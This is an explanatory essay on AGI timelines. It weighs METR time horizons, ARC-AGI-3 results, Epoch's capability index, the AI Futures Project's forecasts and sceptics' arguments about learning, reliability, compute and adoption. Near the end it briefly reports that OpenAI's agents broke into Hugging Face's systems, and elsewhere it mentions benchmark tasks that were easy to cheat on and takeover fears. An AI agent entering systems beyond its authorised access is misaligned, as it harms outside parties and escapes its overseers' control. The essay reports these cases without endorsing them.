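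This is a defensible use of the words, but it sets a lower standard than most forecasters have in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to beat nine in ten professionals in every desk occupation. Comparing models with individual people also hides a difference in how long each can work unsupervised. A person who can answer hard law exam questions can usually work on a case alone for three weeks, while a language model that does better in the exam may still need somebody to check on it every hour.

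### A perfect score and a disputed one

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with one set of supporting software and 99.9% with another.

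The supporting software is called a harness. It passes the state of the game to the model, carries out the model's moves and controls how much of the history the model receives. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The 99.9% comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model can take into account at one time.

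The 62.7% score is better for comparing models, because the supporting software stays the same, while the 99.9% score is better evidence of what a complete system can do. It also seems unfair to stop a machine from managing its notes when people may keep theirs. Neither score shows that Astra is AGI, and ARC Prize has said it isn't claiming it is. A system can learn all of these games and still fail at jobs that take weeks and have no score.

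The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also disputed in September that Astra is AGI. He has objected for years that language models produce fluent falsehoods and reason unreliably about situations unlike those in their training data. Good scores on familiar kinds of problems don't refute his objection, because the training data may have included similar ones. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games to avoid that overlap, so the result counts against the strongest version of his view, but it doesn't measure how often a model will produce falsehoods in ordinary work.

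OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it very intelligent and very unwise, reporting that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Someone who thinks AGI means solving problems could call Astra AGI, but someone who wants to hand it a job probably wouldn't.

### How METR measures a time horizon

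Most people who expect AGI soon don't claim that it has arrived. They point to how quickly AI is improving, and their favourite evidence is METR's time horizon (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025).

They started with tasks in software and AI research, taking some from two existing collections and adding 66 shorter ones. They timed people with relevant expertise on these tasks and had AI models attempt them. For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs:

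P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and b controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model spends on them. A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in 20 minutes. With a 50% success rate, the model may nearly always succeed at some tasks of that length and nearly always fail at others, rather than have an even chance at each one.

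In January, METR (2026) replaced its original tasks with an enlarged set called Time Horizon 1.1. These are its estimates for some leading models, with later ones added:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
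| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR made a correction in March that lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%, so the middle rows are slightly too high.

Ziegler and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using the new tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The forecasters who use the data most tend to settle on about four months.

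Even people who knew the trend well underestimated it. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, with ten months of the year left, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering now seemed much too conservative.

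### Extending the line

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times the horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, or almost exactly seven doublings. The horizon would reach a working year in November 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, or in April 2030 if it doubled every seven months.

The uncertainty about the starting point matters less than the choice of doubling time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. With the faster doubling time, starting from the low end gives a date of February 2028, and starting from the high end gives June 2027. Using the slower doubling time instead delays the date by more than two years.

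So a forecaster needs a reason to prefer one doubling time. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers can't keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on tasks, as rapidly as they have been. If that stage takes 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase it tenfold without buying many more chips. Once the stage takes half, it can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute. The post still puts the chance of AGI within three years at about 50%.

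Another problem with treating every doubling alike is that some are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that above 30 minutes each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty. Progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

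This makes the progress between GPT-4 and the first models with a half-hour horizon look less impressive, and the progress since then more so, because the horizon kept growing at least as fast on the harder stretch. Fithian's result is a reason not to trust a single straight line through the whole series, but it doesn't by itself support later dates.

### The 50% bar

An employer would not keep an accountant who got half of the accounts wrong. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

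Those two figures correspond to b = 1 in METR's formula, which would put the horizon at 99% success at 16 hours divided by 99, or about ten minutes. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because METR would need hundreds of very varied tasks of each length to measure 99% success properly. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of mistakes. If faulty scoring made 2% of them impossible, a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

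Supporters of the trend can reply that requiring a higher success rate delays the date by a fixed amount. If the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of the 50% horizon, it is always two doublings behind, or eight months if each doubling takes four months. Naam himself notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

But the ratio may not stay fixed. According to the November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the success rate of the company's agents on real research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to those rates gives a 50% horizon that grew from under an hour to over two hours, while the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to about 17. A fit to two points is rough, but this difference may explain why OpenAI reported fast progress while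 Naam found very little in the company's 80% figures.

### Tasks that are clean, short and scarce

METR's measurements became unreliable as the time horizons grew longer. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks are thought to take 16 hours or more. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra warned that it had become really hard to tell levels of ability apart. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that METR had nearly exhausted its tasks and needed longer ones.

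With so few long tasks, a few errors in them can change a model's estimate a lot. METR removed or altered tasks that were confusing, had faulty scoring or were easy to cheat on. Faults can also lower models' scores unfairly. Metavert describes cases where METR penalised agents for aiming at a stated target score, although they had followed their instructions.

METR's tasks, like those in other benchmarks, are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. A computer also scores nearly all of METR's tasks, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can score. The time horizon therefore measures AI on the kind of work where it should be improving fastest.

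METR tried to correct some of this in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on programming. In one such task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

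The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. The results weaken the argument that the trend in programming leads to AGI, though they don't refute the trend itself, which METR confirmed. A machine that could do a year of programming but couldn't design a useful test would still need somebody to decide what it should program. Nobody has yet published a long enough series of scores on judgement to show whether it is improving slowly or started late and is catching up.

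### Epoch's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't rely on one set of tasks, so it has to put models on the same scale even if they took different tests. Epoch uses a method from educational testing, in which each question has a difficulty and each model has an ability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. If enough models have taken the same two tests, their scores can show how much harder one test is than the other, so the scale can still be used after all the models do well on the easier one.

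On this scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months, the same rate that forecasters take from METR's data.

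This agreement is less reassuring than it seems because the rule is based on models on METR's chart and both measures rely heavily on programming tasks.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which linked faster progress to reasoning models, used four measures: this index, METR's horizon, a mathematics index and a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months.

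For the first three measures, a separate straight line for reasoning models fitted best, but several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters a great deal for predicting a date, because two curves that match over the next six months can differ by decades on when a score will be reached, and one may level off at a point that the other passes.

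WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, and Epoch warned that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

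### From a trend to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has probably done the most to predict dates from these trends. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The group described its later method in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

The model begins with programming, extending METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's whole programming staff. The required horizon is a guess, which Kokotajlo lowered in spring 2026 from three years to one, at 80% success, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months.

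Using the lower guess, a plain extension from Mythos Preview's four hours needs nine doublings, or three years, and gives an Automated Coder in spring 2029. The model then adjusts for three things that a plain extension leaves out:

- Growth in chips, money and staff may slow, which would bend the trend down.
- AI may speed up AI research, which would bend it up.
- Each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last. If an AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, its horizon must at some point become infinite, which steady doubling never achieves.

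The last adjustment is the most debatable, because current data can't show when the curve would turn upwards. So in August 2026 the group added other ways of estimating the date. The one it prefers is based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them twice as fast today, the extra speed is 1 times their unaided speed. If an Automated Coder would make programming 20 times as fast, the extra speed would then be 19 times. If the extra speed doubles every five months, growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

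The next part of the model is about "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster programming helps only until researchers run short of compute for experiments. Better taste lets them learn more from each experiment. When an AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, the group calls the AI a Superhuman AI Researcher, and a company could then do without its human researchers.

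Finally, the model calculates how fast such a system would improve its successors. One milestone is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. This is close to what other people mean by AGI, but the group admits that its translation from research skill to general ability is very rough. In some simulations, superintelligence arrives within months of research being automated, while in others progress fades until people add more compute.

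The model's forecast depends on the forecaster, who enters guesses for the uncertain quantities, runs many simulations, and adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's simulations had a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. His range was wide, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before 2085.

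### The November revision

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder forward to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's to mid-2028. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised the group's forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

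Press stories that give the group's dates from early 2026 are therefore out of date. Those dates were also mostly for an Automated Coder, which is an easier milestone, so the change is larger than the years alone suggest. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030.

The group was surprised because Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. That is the factor Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's estimates. They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

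| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's contribution to research per point of Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
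| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The six methods are not independent, so their near agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Most of them depend on what is happening at Anthropic, and several use METR's estimate or the staff's own reports. If the true overall speed-up is near 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, several of the dates in the table would all move later.

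The February date is also weak because it rests on a few simulations that were very unlikely under the group's model, kept because they matched METR's estimate. In most of these, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. The date moved later when the group also required that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May.

The evidence for that assumption is mixed. In preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on problems whose answers could be checked. But ten days after the forecast came out, METR reported that models had not designed a single useful test. METR assessed public models, and Anthropic's internal ones may be better. Designing tests is also only one part of research. Still, a model that can pick the better of two experiments may be much worse at thinking of an experiment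 worth doing.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their calculations might contain errors. They also tried to find out why their earlier model had been wrong, but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. This is a serious gap, because it is hard to know how far to trust a corrected model without knowing what caused the error. Still, ignoring METR's estimate would have been worse. The group has also moved its dates later before, when its December 2025 model put full automation of programming three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had.

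Zvi Mowshowitz, at thezvi, agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%, and said he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He also thought that people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described much the same thing.

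The condition about slowing down now matters in practice. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while Donald Trump and the head of the chip company Nvidia did not. A forecast of what will actually happen should therefore be somewhat later than the group's dates.

### What other short forecasts are about

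Well-known people's predictions that AGI will arrive soon are often grouped together as "AGI timelines", though they concern different events. According to The Decoder, Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of his "minimal AGI", which would match most people, by 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecast has a similar date but concerns AI that could replace the best experts in every field. That is a much higher bar, so Legg's forecast is considerably less bold.

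Anthropic forecast something far more demanding. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The term meant, among other things, AI with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The post was sceptical of the forecast. In October 2026 people were still directing Anthropic's research, with AI mainly assisting, so the forecast has only a few months left to come true.

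Speaking for himself in November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody, or something, would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him. He gave no date for AGI there and put no number on "reasonable". Such a disaster might not require AGI, for example if people used a narrower system to attack computer networks, and AGI could arrive without a disaster.

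Cotra's statement in the same article is closer to a forecast about machine ability. She said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She was describing where a simple extension of the evidence leads, not giving her own median estimate.

Mother Jones calls the prediction that the government will be overthrown by May an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom expect such extreme risks in a few years. The people who fear takeover are a small community who read the same reports and often know each other. When several of them shortened their forecasts in the same fortnight, they were mostly responding to one METR report, so anyone who has already taken it into account shouldn't count each new forecast as further evidence.

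## Why do others expect it to take decades?

Most people who expect AGI to take decades accept that AI has improved quickly. Some think current methods lack an ability that more training won't supply. Others think the chips, power and money behind recent progress can't keep growing at this rate, or that businesses will take a long time to put capable machines to work. Since the summer of 2026, the leading AI companies have also begun to hold back some of their own work, which is another reason to expect later dates.

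Doubts about the methods were mainstream not long ago. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers, published a survey of 475 of them. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The survey records opinion at a time when reasoning models were only months old and agents that could work alone for hours hardly existed. The question also wasn't about dates, so someone could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2030 if they thought researchers would soon find whatever was missing.

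### Learning on the job

Critics now most often mention continual learning, the ability to keep learning from work after training ends. A language model can read notes about yesterday's work, but its parameters normally stay fixed once the developer releases it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained in June 2025 why notes may not be enough for AI to learn a job. He described a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next one notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes, because players improve by practising. Patel thought there was an even chance that AI would learn office jobs as easily as people do by 2032, which is later than many forecasts but not decades away.

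Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told Patel that October that AGI was about a decade away. He said agents couldn't remember what people told them and weren't good enough at using a computer. He thought these problems were solvable but hard. He also described reinforcement learning as "sucking supervision through a straw", because a model may work for a long time and then learn only from whether its final answer was right. Turing had made much the same complaint about teaching a child with only "yes" and "no".

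Part of Karpathy's list soon became outdated. In January 2026 he wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to having agents write about 80% of it. But better coding doesn't show that agents have become better at remembering.

Notes can replace some memory. The same GPT-6 Astra model did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when OpenAI's own software managed its history. But those games are short, and a job can last for years. Voss describes the complaint that current models soon stop improving at a given task, while people keep adapting for as long as they hold the job. A good test would compare an agent's performance on its first and hundredth days in a job, using the same model throughout.

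### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has argued for years that language models are bound to be unreliable. A model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still good is then

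(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in 10,000, the chance is 37% after 10,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 100,000.

Agents now finish many tasks that take people hours, and they may write hundreds of thousands of tokens along the way. The formula wrongly assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. A model that runs its code and sees an error message can fix the problem. The argument still has some force where nothing reveals a mistake, which may be why the agents in Kirgis's study repaired crashed machines but stuck with bad research decisions.

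Karpathy's version of the argument, which he calls the "march of nines", is harder to dismiss. At Tesla, he found that getting from 90% reliability to 99% took about as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%. The later nines matter a lot in long jobs. If a job has 100 steps that must all go right, a worker who gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of jobs, and one who gets 99.9% right finishes 90%.

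Naam's figures from OpenAI suggest that reliability is improving slowly. The length of real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time hardly grew between June and October. Of the abilities that critics call missing, reliability is the one for which the 2026 evidence best supports them. But each added nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, still takes a finite amount of work. If each took two years, a system that is 90% reliable today would be 99.99% reliable in six.

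### Text and the world

LeCun's deeper objection is that text contains too little of the world. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If two million optic nerve fibres each carry about a byte a second, the child has seen roughly

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun wants systems that learn from video to predict what will happen next, in terms of abstract features and not every pixel, and that plan with those predictions. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

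The comparison of bytes proves less than it seems to. Most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as a moment before, and people born blind grow up as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun could correctly reply that they still touch things and move around, but then the argument would no longer depend on the optic nerve.

Some of his specific predictions have failed. In January 2022 he said that if you push a table with an object on it, the object moves too, and that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. By the end of that year, OpenAI's models could answer such questions. The philosopher Margaret Boden wrote for Project Syndicate in 2017 that AGI was "still a pipe dream" and that an AI would never match an appropriate human response to someone's feelings. In a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues, health professionals rated a chatbot's answers to patients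 as more empathetic than doctors' answers. Boden also said a machine's sympathy would be meaningless, which such a comparison can't test.

AI models have also gained some ability to learn from a few examples. François Chollet's first ARC benchmark, built in 2019, consists of puzzles that each show a handful of examples of an unknown rule. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of them in 2024, and its reasoning model o3 solved 87.5% that December, using a huge amount of computing. Voss reports that Chollet said in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Chollet regards such models as a sophisticated way of retrieving and recombining what they have seen. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are hard to reconcile with that view. But a model still needs far more training than a child does before it can learn a new puzzle from three examples.

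Chollet's standard for AGI includes real invention. In *AI #196* (26 November), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people mainly need to check that the program states the right theorem. If it does, very few people could still say that machines can't do original mathematics. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute would say that it is wrong to infer general intelligence from this, because narrow successes don't automatically add up to it.

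### Hands

Robots' physical skills have improved less. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robot companies are collecting the wrong data. Many train humanoid robots on videos of people using their hands. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a video records nothing that they sense. Brooks added that speech and image recognition succeeded only after engineers had spent decades learning how to capture sound and pictures, and that nobody has done the equivalent for touch. In January 2026 he predicted that the dexterity of deployable robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

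Voss summarises a related argument from the AI hardware researcher Tim Dettmers that a robot has to collect its data by acting in the real world, which is too expensive for many uses. Somebody could still pay for this or use better simulators, and AI systems that are good at engineering could help design the sensors. Nothing in 2026 has yet proved Brooks wrong. His argument implies a late date for HLMI, which covers physical work, but not for definitions such as Legg's that require only cognitive tasks.

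### What happens if compute grows more slowly

The usual measures of capability rise by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Steady progress therefore requires inputs to grow exponentially. If they grew by a fixed amount each year, progress would slow.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects this to start mattering in 2027. He thinks developers have already used up the cheapest ways to scale. For years they expanded the initial training on text, then they turned to reinforcement learning and to letting models think for longer before they answer. From OpenAI's charts, Ord estimated that matching the improvement from 100 times as much thinking would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. There is little room left for such increases, because xAI already spent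 about as much on reinforcement learning as on initial training for Grok 4. Longer thinking also adds a cost to every task, which the user pays.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from early 2026, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", since a lot of new compute was still arriving. He added that he wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising, because a benchmark that ignores cost may not show that cost is rising very fast. Progress in 2026 is therefore consistent with his forecast. The thread's summary of another of his essays suggests that the cost of running agents may be growing even faster than the length of their tasks. If so, AI could meet a definition based on ability some time before it qualifies as HLMI, which has to be cheaper than people. The agents in Chen's study were still far cheaper than people, so cost wasn't yet the obstacle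 there.

A forum reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, points out that spending is only one input. Better algorithms increase effective compute about threefold a year, and better hardware increases it about 1.4-fold, so even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy, effective compute would grow about 4.2-fold a year.

The table shows what that would mean if the time horizon and Epoch's capabilities index both follow effective compute. The starting points are the recent growth rate of about 10.7-fold a year and a time horizon that doubles every four months. Mythos Preview's four-hour horizon would have to double nine times to reach the working year that the AI Futures Project requires of an Automated Coder.

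| What keeps growing | Effective compute, per year | Index points, per year | Nine doublings take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending, hardware and algorithms | 10.7 times | 15 | 3 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.2 times | 9 | 5 years |
| Hardware only | 1.4 times | 2 | 21 years |

A halt in the growth of spending delays the date by two years. A delay of decades also requires progress in algorithms to stop almost completely, so people who expect decades because of compute are mostly relying on a claim about algorithms. Progress could slow that much if researchers need ever more compute to find better algorithms, or if diminishing returns set in faster than they have so far.

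Forecasts of a slowdown have also been wrong before. In late 2024 many people in the industry thought that making models bigger had stopped working. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from that time, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying that "the 2010s were the age of scaling". The essay called it premature to declare model scaling dead. Progress then sped up, because reasoning models gave developers something new to scale. Ord can fairly answer that developers can't count on finding something new to scale every time.

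### Power, chips, data and money

Epoch AI studied the physical limits in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). It estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow by 2030:

- Power would allow about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
- The supply of chips would allow about 9 × 10²⁹.
- Data would allow about 2 × 10³⁰.
- The time that signals take to pass through a very large model would allow about 3 × 10³¹.

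The lowest of these is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. So Epoch's main reply to people who expect a slowdown before 2030 is that training compute can still grow a lot, if companies are willing to pay for it.

Power is the limit people discuss most. Epoch's September 2026 ranking lists xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating AI data centres, at about 946 megawatts. That is just below the one to five gigawatts that Epoch's study projected for a single site by 2030. Epoch's researchers argued in December 2025 that power is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so companies can afford to pay well above the normal price for gas turbines, solar panels and batteries. That seems right for the next few years, but companies still face queues for turbines and grid connections.

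Memory is harder to replace. AI chips need a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make nearly all of it. One of them, SK Hynix, had sold its entire output for 2026 by October 2025, and a new factory takes years to build. The chips' performance per watt is also rising more slowly. Based on figures from Dettmers that Voss gives, it rose by about 76% with one generation of Nvidia's chips and 47% with the next. Dettmers predicted in December 2025 that AI progress would stall by 2027.

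Epoch estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Developers can make their own practice problems for reinforcement learning, but mainly in subjects such as programming, where a computer can check the answer. A shortage of text might therefore slow progress in judgement and writing more than in programming.

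Money is the firmest limit. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At that growth rate they would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of the American economy, so growth has to slow before then. Investors are still interested. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest such sale in history. That amount would cover about six weeks of the four companies' planned spending for 2026.

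This and METR's tentative finding that no shortage would stop Anthropic's progress within a year suggest that the limits are more likely to matter around 2030 than in 2027. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, it could plausibly take much longer, because compute will no longer be growing as fast.

### A normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They count even technologies as important as electricity as "normal".

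Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, individuals taking up the products, and organisations changing how they work to suit the products. Each stage has its own speed. Factory owners began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the big gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, after they had redesigned their buildings to give each machine its own motor. The pace is slower still in areas where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it looked better in testing than it was in use.

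They also argue that slow adoption slows the growth of AI's abilities. Much of what a good lawyer or manager knows isn't written down, and a system can learn it only by doing the work, at the pace clients and regulators allow. This part of the argument matters most for the date of AGI, and it depends on the same claim about learning on the job that Patel and Karpathy make.

Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. People can use a chatbot without rebuilding a factory, and many doctors and lawyers began using one without waiting for their employers to decide. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the people behind *AI 2027* published a list of points they agreed on, including that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be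 normal if people built and deployed it in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether it will come soon.

Another reply is that the feedback loop in AI research needs very few adopters. Anthropic already has Claude write most of its code, and it can keep doing so even if hospitals take thirty years to adopt AI. Slow adoption could still delay Anthropic indirectly, by leaving it less revenue to pay for chips.

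Adoption figures support both sides to some extent. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months with the question unchanged, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. That is fast for a business technology, but at half a percentage point a month, the share would not reach 50% until early 2031. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails also counts the same as one that has automated its accounts.

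These figures don't affect when AGI arrives under definitions that require only ability. Suppose a system in 2030 could do every desk job, but firms took until 2050 to use it widely. By Legg's definition, AGI would have arrived in 2030. Slow adoption wouldn't postpone HLMI or full automation of labour either, because both are defined by what is feasible. But Cotra's transformative AI has to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has proposed judging AGI by whether the world economy grows at 10% a year. The system in this example might not meet those standards until the 2040s. Some of the disagreement between people who say "five years" and people who say "decades" is only about whether to count from when the technology is able to do the work or from when it has changed the economy.

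### Slowing down on purpose

OpenAI began to slow some of its work after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold after the two-week pause, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

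On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and the industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

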